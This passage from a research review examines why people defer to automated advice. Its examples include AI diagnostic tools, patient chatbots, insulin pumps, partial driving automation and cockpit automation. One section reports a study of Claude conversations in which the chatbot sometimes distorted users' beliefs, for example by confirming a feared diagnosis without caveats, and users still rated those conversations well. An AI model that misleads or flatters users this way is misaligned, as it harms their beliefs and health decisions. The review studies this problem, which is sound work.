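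The researchers did not vary the citations at random. Although they told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that some physicians checked wrong advice and followed it because the check misled them. If so, more time or a stronger incentive to check would not be enough to protect people.

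### When doctors resist good advice

In some trials, doctors have gained little from a model that does well alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

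Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh's team in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Even then, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

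How much doctors benefit from a diagnostic model depends partly on their experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Much of the gain disappeared when the lists were biased. Less experienced doctors can learn the most from a good tool but are also the least able to recognise a bad answer, so a hospital cannot easily give them the tool's help without the risk that they will accept its mistakes.

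### Whether felt control explains these errors

All these doctors could reject the advice, and this kind of veto might create an illusion of control. But none of these experiments used a rating of control as a main outcome. Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists how confident they were in their own ratings and how accurate they thought the AI was. Chanda and colleagues asked about citations. The trial in Pakistan scored the physicians' reasoning and their leading diagnosis.

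Very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less than inexperienced ones did, although both had the same power to reject a suggestion and the very experienced ones probably felt more in charge of the diagnosis. If feeling in control were the main cause of deference, one might expect the very experienced radiologists to follow wrong suggestions more. However, they are also better at spotting errors, which could outweigh any effect of feeling in control.

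Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. Doctors do not operate a human expert as they do a tool, so the controls that a machine gives its users seem unnecessary to explain the effect. Uncertainty about the diagnosis and respect for a source that is usually right could together explain both results.

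### Benefits and harms in working clinics

The best evidence that AI helps patients comes from breast screening. The Swedish trial MASAI randomised about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had a 44% lower reading workload.

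If those radiologists had been relying on the AI and overlooking cancers that it missed, more women should have developed symptoms of cancer between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, close enough that the researchers concluded only that AI support was no worse. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

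This is consistent with the experiments that used planted errors. Radiologists may be just as easy to mislead in the clinic, but a system that is seldom wrong will rarely mislead them, and it can often help them find cancers they would have overlooked.

Colonoscopy shows similar gains, but their value is less certain. In a trial of 685 patients, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the additional adenomas were small. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that doctors using such software also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, though this may not prevent any cancers, and that nobody yet knows whether finding more tiny growths saves lives.

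There is much less evidence of harm to actual patients. Sánchez cites an opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A claim does not establish that the AI was wrong or that a doctor deferred to it. But researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, so they could easily miss a rare harm.

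*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a real-world trial in which a chatbot assisted patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot's reasoning by comparing their notes on these patients with notes on patients who had not used it. They found no detectable difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the comparison could miss a doctor who adopted one wrong suggestion in a hundred.

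Hospitals can also install a system whose failures no individual doctor could notice. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor could dismiss a false alarm after examining the patient, but a doctor who waited for an alert could not overrule the model when it missed a case. Nor could a doctor who saw a few alerts a week have calculated either figure. Only the hospital or the manufacturer had enough data to discover the problem, so the case fits the view that institutions leave clinicians in control in name only.

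### Whether doctors lose skill

Even a very accurate tool could do harm if doctors who rely on it become worse at working without it. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in plant operators. The main evidence in medicine is a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection software with those done without it in the three months after. In the later period, the doctors used the software for some patients but not others.

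Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the colonoscopies they still performed without it afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. A fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall, because other things may have changed in the same months. Doctors might have used the software for patients more likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for ordinary colonoscopy. If doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones, a drop in the share of high-risk patients from 42% to 12% would lower the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in anyone's skill. That would be a very large shift, so a change in patients seems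 more likely to explain part of the fall than all of it. Season, staffing or workload could also have contributed.

If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively when there is no box, but still be able to recognise an adenoma. A reminder might correct this, whereas a loss of skill would require retraining. Researchers could test for a loss of skill by asking doctors to search recorded colonoscopies as carefully as they can. Poor results would suggest that the doctors had lost the ability to find adenomas as well as the habit of searching actively.

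A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used software to detect polyps. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured skill by the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

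| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. When they no longer had it, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any decline might therefore be temporary.

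But the Norwegian results do not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, they are statistically consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. That would be almost as large as the Polish fall in percentage points, though the two studies counted different things. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The others had gained more than a year's practice since the study began, which could have hidden a decline. And because the software did not improve the experienced doctors' results, they may never have relied on it much.

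A stronger study would give the software to randomly chosen doctors and regularly have all the doctors, with or without the software, examine randomly chosen patients unaided. If only the doctors given the software got worse at these unaided examinations, neither the season nor a change in patients could explain the difference.

### Patients who ask a chatbot about symptoms

Patients usually know less medicine than doctors, so they are less able to recognise a wrong answer. They also have to decide what to tell the machine. Bean and colleagues found that members of the public who used language models to judge symptoms did far worse than the models did alone.

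That gap could look like a simple failure to trust good advice. But researchers who test a model alone give it a complete description of the case, while a patient may leave out the symptom that matters. The patient reaches the right conclusion only if three things happen:

patient gives the key facts × model then answers correctly × patient recognises and accepts the answer

Suppose 70% of patients mention the key symptom, the model is right for 95% of those patients and none of the others, and 60% of the patients who receive a right answer accept it. Then about 40% of patients (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6) reach the right conclusion, even though the model would be right for 95% if they all mentioned the symptom. If every patient trusted the model completely, the figure would rise only to 66.5%. The other 33.5% would accept wrong answers, and most of them would be patients who hadn't mentioned the symptom.

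The last step can also fail when patients trust the model. A model may list four possible conditions, and a patient who picks the wrong one may think they are following its advice. More trust would not help the patient choose. The model might help more by asking about symptoms the patient had not mentioned, as a doctor would, and by stating clearly which condition seemed most likely and how soon the patient should seek care.

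Patients may have more control over the advice they get than they feel they have. Someone who types "headache" may get very different advice from someone who types "sudden headache and stiff neck", because the second description suggests an emergency. The first person may think the answer was independent of them, without realising how much it depended on what they left out. This is the reverse of an illusion of control, but it can also lead people to accept a wrong answer.

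### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Unlike experiments with invented symptoms, these conversations can show how people consult chatbots about their own lives. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values. They called this disempowerment potential and had another Claude model rate it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

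Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements occurred in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

The researchers also rated how far users treated Claude as an authority. They rated about 1 in 3,900 of the 1.5 million conversations as severe, meaning that users explicitly submitted to Claude, for example by calling it "Master" or asking its permission for everyday decisions. Milder cases, such as telling Claude that it was the expert on some subject, occurred in about 1 in 175. Conversations in which users treated Claude more as an authority were more likely to show signs of harm, although treating a source as an authority is not harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues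 note that people often do so appropriately with doctors.

Health and wellness was among the topics with the highest rates, with moderate or severe potential in about 5% of conversations, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development. Anthropic illustrates the scale with a user who fears a rare disease because of common symptoms. The rating is "none" if Claude replies that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats.

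The rating in this example depends on what Claude wrote, not on what the user then believed or did. The user might have ignored the reply, or seen a doctor the next day and learned that it was wrong. In about 1 in 2,000 conversations, Sharma and colleagues did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. They regard this as a minimum, since a user who comes to harm may never return to report it.

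Automatic ratings are also less certain when the problem being rated is rare. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it counted in that category. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of those given by people. However, that standard counts a severe rating as a match when a person would have chosen moderate, so it is little help in judging how accurate the count of severe cases is. The first stage of screening also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been kept, which would make the count too low.

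The most deferential users do not seem to have had an illusion of control. Someone who writes "you know better than me" is openly giving up their judgement. Anthropic likewise describes users as giving up control voluntarily, by asking what to do and accepting the answer with little resistance. But the researchers could see only what people wrote, and did not ask how much control they felt. A user who copied Claude's advice while believing that the decision was entirely their own might not have revealed that belief in the conversation.

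Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to other conversations. Users who appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice gave lower ratings than usual, and some expressed regret, but those who had adopted false beliefs kept rating the conversations highly. A patient's satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its medical advice was sound.

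### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Some medical devices give patients real control over their health. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin because their bodies make almost none, and too much or too little can be dangerous. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software uses the readings to adjust the dose from a pump. In most systems, users still enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal so the pump can deliver a larger dose.

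Entering a meal, changing the target or pausing an automated insulin pump does alter how much insulin the user receives. When users leave the small adjustments to the software, their glucose typically stays in a healthy range for more of the day, and they can sleep while the pump responds to changes overnight. They would lose much of that benefit if they insisted on approving every adjustment, so deferring to the pump is usually sensible.

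Users could feel more in control at mealtimes than they are. Suppose a user needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and underestimates a meal by 30 grams. The pump delivers three units too few at first, but its software detects the rising glucose and adds two units over the next few hours. The user sees a modest rise and may conclude that the estimate was nearly right. As in the joystick experiments, the machine's corrections have masked most of the person's error. If the sensor then fails and the user has to calculate doses alone, the same misjudgement leaves them three units short instead of one.

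If the tube that carries insulin under the skin slips out, insulin can leak away while the insulin pump records each dose as delivered. The software responds to rising glucose by increasing the dose, but the extra insulin leaks away too. A user who looks only at the dose record will think the system is correcting the high glucose, while one who knows when glucose should have started to fall can check the tube, replace it and inject insulin by hand.

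## Deference to machines in driving, flying and emergencies

A doctor who doubts a computer's diagnosis can usually take a few minutes to check it. A driver or pilot may have only seconds, because the machine is already acting. They can defer to it without choosing to, by stepping in too late.

### Drivers who watched their car hit something

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how well people supervise a car that almost never makes a mistake. Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. On a Swedish test track, each sat in a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. They had to supervise the Volvo and could steer or brake at any time. After half an hour, the car in front swerved to reveal either a car-shaped balloon or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

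In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole journey, but asked them to supervise it. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked by itself.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the object, so 76 drivers had to avoid it themselves. All of them had received information about the car's limits, and 60 had taken a half-hour lesson explaining that the car would not detect objects on the road. They also got a warning if they looked away too much. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

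Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not seem to prevent crashes. Of the 60 drivers who took the lesson, 9 of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to. With groups this small, the results are consistent with anything from the rule lowering the crash rate by about 16 percentage points to raising it by about 29.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined the same 76 drivers in more detail. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never tried to steer. After the event, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before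 reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver.

The high-trust drivers therefore seem to have noticed the danger as early as the others but acted later. However, the crash may have affected the ratings, since someone who has just hit an object without steering may explain it afterwards as trust. So Pipkorn and colleagues say only that trust and crashing were associated, not that trust caused the crashes.

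The setting may also have encouraged people to do nothing. The track had no other traffic, two researchers rode in the car, and some drivers who crashed said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than most people would.

These experiments had no group that drove manually, so they cannot show how many drivers would have hit the object without automation. A recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with hands-off partial automation. Drivers began to respond to hazards later with the automation, and so came closer to a collision. The study found only one isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, which may have been due to chance. As on the test track, the delay seems to occur mostly between seeing the danger and acting on it.

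### Waiting for the car to act

If people defer to machines because checking doesn't seem worth the effort, that would explain the long glances in the first experiment. It explains the crashes in the other two less well, because those drivers had already seen the object and could have turned the wheel with almost no effort. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

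That is a mistaken belief about the machine, but a driver may combine it with a belief about themselves. Someone who thinks "I'll steer if the car doesn't" is relying on being able to override the car, but the time to do so soon runs out. Suppose a driver expects the car to brake two seconds before the object, as it did in the first experiment. If the driver takes half a second to realise that it isn't braking and another half a second to start steering, one second remains to get round the object. The typical high-trust driver began steering with about that much time left. One driver who crashed said they had been about to steer but thought the car would do it.

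If other drivers reasoned this way, their crashes fit well with the view that people defer because they feel in control. But Wen and colleagues cite the same study to support the view that people defer because they no longer feel in control. The study's researchers asked drivers about trust, sleepiness and the urge to intervene, but not about how much control they felt they had, so either view could be right.

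Seeing the car fail once did not prevent later crashes. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. The drivers may have treated the drift as a separate fault, or 15 minutes of good driving by the car may have restored their trust.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

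Drivers on public roads have also failed to respond to obstacles in plain view. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that allows hands-free driving, hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. Three people in the other vehicles died.

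In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

| Where the driver looked | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, and his car had warned him twice. Another driver, in an older car without cruise control, had seen the stationary vehicle just before the crash and changed lanes to avoid it.

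In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Its driver was under the influence of alcohol and was probably using a phone she held at the top of the steering wheel.

The NTSB named overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause of both crashes. It inferred this from what the drivers did, but drivers of ordinary cars also drink before driving, use phones and look at screens. In San Antonio, at least, the automation probably made the distraction possible. Someone steering manually at 75 mph could hardly look away for half of the last 30 seconds before the crash without drifting out of the lane.

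Both drivers had real control, since each could have braked and, according to the NTSB, had enough time to see the hazard. The San Antonio crash fits the view that checking seems not to be worth the effort, because the driver may have seen little reason to keep watching during half an hour of driving. The Philadelphia crash is hard to use as a test of any of the four accounts because alcohol was involved.

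The investigation also supports part of the institutional account. Ford let drivers use hands-free mode in roadworks, set cruising speeds up to 20 mph above the limit and turn off automatic emergency braking. The NTSB criticises the lack of federal guidance for such systems. These choices made the car easier to misuse, but drivers could still stop it.

About two weeks later, the San Antonio driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", which is the closest thing to evidence about felt control. He may have believed it, since he kept glancing up, or he may have been protecting himself after a fatal crash. He could also have felt attentive without feeling in control. Investigators couldn't ask him about this because he declined to speak to the NTSB.

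### What driver monitoring changes

Ford's monitoring software also rated the San Antonio driver as attentive during those five seconds. It warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds continuously, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore keep looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.4 without ever getting a warning. That driver would be looking away 92% of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 160 metres before each glance up.

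In Philadelphia, the camera registered the driver as looking forward, but could not distinguish the road from a phone held in the driver's line of sight. The NTSB wants Ford to detect such phone use and to add up short distractions over a longer period. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already requires cars to detect repeated glances away from the road to earn its top ratings.

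Other manufacturers have similar problems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, reports in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that most partial driving automation systems have some safeguards to keep drivers attentive, but that these are not robust enough. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. According to Kahn and colleagues, the regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

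In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent warnings and to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA opened an investigation into that remedy four months later. Knowing how a system works may not keep drivers attentive either. In 2016, Tesla's president wrote that he had driven past exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

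Monitoring can make drivers look at the road. None of the 16 drivers in Victor and colleagues' second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of 30 in the first, although clearer instructions may have contributed. Monitoring could prevent many crashes like the one in San Antonio but still do little for drivers like those who crashed on the test track, because a camera cannot detect when a driver who is watching an obstacle expects the car to avoid it.

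Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Some cars let people make small steering adjustments without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This fits the idea that losing the feeling of control makes people disengage. But the study relied on what people said they would do, and drivers who like to steer may have chosen these cars.

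Most of the drivers in that study thought their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. Those who were wrong had a false belief about their control, but this is different from believing that they were doing the steering. Owners of the two kinds of car gave different answers despite this common belief in shared control, which suggests that the experience of steering does more to keep people involved than the belief that they can steer.

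### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Two crashes are too few to show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. IIHS (2024) compared insurance claims and police reports for cars with and without it and found no clear safety benefit.

Police reports do not clearly show that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had cruise control that keeps a set distance, and 62% for those that had partial automation as well. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where people have little reason to use it. The cars that had it were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark.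 Among BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on the rate of crashes in which the car left its lane.

The evidence for emergency braking alone is much stronger. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that analyses crash data with carmakers, links it to nearly 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries among models from 2021 to 2023. The system brakes only when a collision is close, so the driver still does all the ordinary driving and has little chance to stop paying attention.

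The IIHS results do not rule out some harm. The data did not show whether anyone had switched the automation on, and most owners use it only occasionally. If drivers used it for 10% of their miles and it raised the crash rate on those miles by 30%, their total crash rate would rise by only 3%, which such studies could easily miss. The cars were 5 to 11 years old, so newer systems may be better or worse.

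Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving partial automation, but they can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB. US rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring this, and the NTSB has now asked it to introduce the requirement.

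### Taking more risk because a device protects

People can also respond to a safety device by taking more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. If better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance on a wet road from 50 metres to 40, a driver who then follows the car in front 10 metres more closely loses the whole benefit.

This risk compensation is different from deference, because the brakes make no decision for the driver to accept. The driver still steers, brakes and judges the distance, and may be paying full attention. Risk compensation can also be a reasonable choice if the driver knows how much the brakes help and would rather arrive sooner than be safer. It involves an illusion of control only if the driver overestimates what they can do with the new brakes.

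The best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Some of its taxis had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard, and others of the same make did not. Aschenbrenner and Biehl reported in 1994 that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents over three years than the rest. Observers who rode as passengers without telling the drivers why noted that those with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately.

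Later research supports a weaker version of this result. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo found in 1997 that Norwegian taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other vehicles more closely. But Kahane and Dang, in a large American study for NHTSA in 2009, estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% for cars, with almost no net effect on fatal ones. Drivers in general therefore seem to have offset only part of the benefit by driving less carefully. Automatic emergency braking also appears to have reduced rear-end crashes, which could not have happened if people always compensated fully.

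The taxi study did not measure how much control drivers felt they had. Those who took bends faster may have felt more in control, or may just have known they could brake harder. None of the four accounts of deference applies directly, because each explains why someone lets a machine decide. But a driver using partial automation could both defer and compensate, for example by letting the car steer while setting a higher speed.

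### Students and pilots in simulated flights

Experiments on flying allow a closer comparison between people with and without a machine's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Half also received computer prompts about when to respond and what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the prompts might not be.

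Students who used the computer responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report. Students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

The task was not too hard, since the students without a computer did so well. The computer seems to have led the others to stop watching the gauges, which fits the view that people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort. That view explains their response to the computer's recommendations less well, since they only had to compare these with gauges already on display. The researchers did not measure how much control the students felt they had. Both groups could choose what to do, so making the final decision themselves did not protect the students with a computer.

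Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, tested 25 airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. The pilots missed about half of the automation failures that they could have noticed from other displays. The simulator also displayed a false engine fire message while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that a message alone would not be enough reason to shut down an engine.

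Many of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. It is therefore risky to rely on what people say after an accident about how carefully they checked. The pilots sincerely believed their false memories even though they had no fatal crash to explain, so the San Antonio driver could also have been sincerely mistaken.

This study also comes closer than most to measuring felt control. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. This supports the view that people defer when they stop feeling responsible for the outcome, and counts against the view that feeling in charge makes them careless. But feeling accountable is not the same as feeling in control, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to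 check. The researchers also tried to change how accountable pilots were, but this made no significant difference to their performance.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders and published its final report in 2012.

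The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet while the captain rested outside the cockpit and two co-pilots flew. At 2:10 a.m., ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings no longer agreed, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

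One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded continuously, but the co-pilot added power and kept the nose up. The airspeed readings had become valid again within about a minute. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had stalled and was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

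The autopilot had stopped flying the plane, so the crew were not deferring to it. The stall warning was correct, but they did not follow it. Neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. If they deferred to anything, it was the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot which way to move the controls. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA thought they might have led the crew to believe that their actions were right, but could not establish whether the co-pilot followed them.

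There is better evidence that the crew misread the machine's signals. When the measured airspeed fell very low, the computer treated its data as invalid and silenced the stall warning, even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could then make the warning start again. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

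*The Autopilot Problem* (Draeger, 2023) argues that the pilots flew as if the protection against stalling still worked, because their training had not taught them that it would switch off. But within about 20 seconds of the disconnection, one co-pilot read out a message about the change in the aircraft's protections. He may not have understood what it meant for his colleague's flying, so it is more likely that the pilots didn't understand the change than that they weren't told about it.

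According to the BEA, the co-pilots had also not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The BEA recommended practical exercises to make sure pilots understand the physics of flight. The accident closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the automation had done nearly all of the high-altitude flying and then returned control without warning, in conditions the crew had never practised. It therefore supports the second account's claims about skill and information more than its claims about feelings.

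Unusually, the recording includes a remark about control. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the co-pilot who was flying said that he no longer had any control of the aircraft. Yet his own commands were helping to keep it stalled, so he had more influence than he felt he had, which is the opposite of an illusion of control. But he said this when the aircraft was already falling, so it does not show how he felt in the first minute, when he made the mistake, or in the hours before, when the autopilot was flying.

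### Wrong numbers and hidden software

Two Alaska Airlines flights are clearer examples of deference. In January 2023, the tails of both aircraft hit the runway during take-off, within six minutes of each other, because software had calculated the wrong take-off weights. Draeger thinks the crews should have noticed that the figures were 20,000 to 30,000 pounds lower than usual. She suggests that they were used to the software being right and had never done the calculation by hand. Her explanation, which she acknowledges is speculation, combines the view that checking seems not worth the effort with Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. The airline's duty director of operations did intervene after the second incident, stopping all of its flights across the country.

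Nominal control can be fatal even when people resist the machine, as it was in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to change how the aircraft handled, relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash. The crews had formal authority over the aircraft but not the knowledge to use it.

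### Following a robot through smoke

In an emergency, people may have neither the time nor the knowledge to judge a machine's advice. Robinette, Li and colleagues studied such a situation in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Each participant followed a robot to a meeting room in an unfamiliar building. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the participant was inside the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. In the corridor, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building that the participant had not used, but the participant could also leave the way they had come in.

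All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. Because that group was so small, its result is compatible with a true rate of about 80%, which would still be striking.

But following the robot was not clearly a mistake, because it was pointing to an exit and participants had no way of knowing which route was safer. In a smaller follow-up, the robot gave obviously bad advice by pointing into a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Two of the six participants tried to go in, two waited beside the robot and two left the way they had come. People seem to have been much less willing to follow the robot when they could see that its advice made no sense, though most still did not simply leave.

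The same research group got a different result when people used a robot to find their way out of a virtual maze. After the robot guided them badly, their trust in it fell by about half, and people who trusted it less were less likely to use it again. Real smoke and a real robot may make people more deferential, or participants in a university building may have been partly trusting the researchers not to let a robot lead them into danger.

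None of the four accounts fully explains the evacuation result. The robot had no buttons or settings that could make people feel in control of it, and participants had not used it long enough to lose skills or become complacent. Checking the exits would have taken time they might not have had, so the account that checking doesn't seem worthwhile fits best. But the researchers did not ask how much control people felt they had. Some may have felt helpless and others free to turn back as soon as the robot's route looked wrong.
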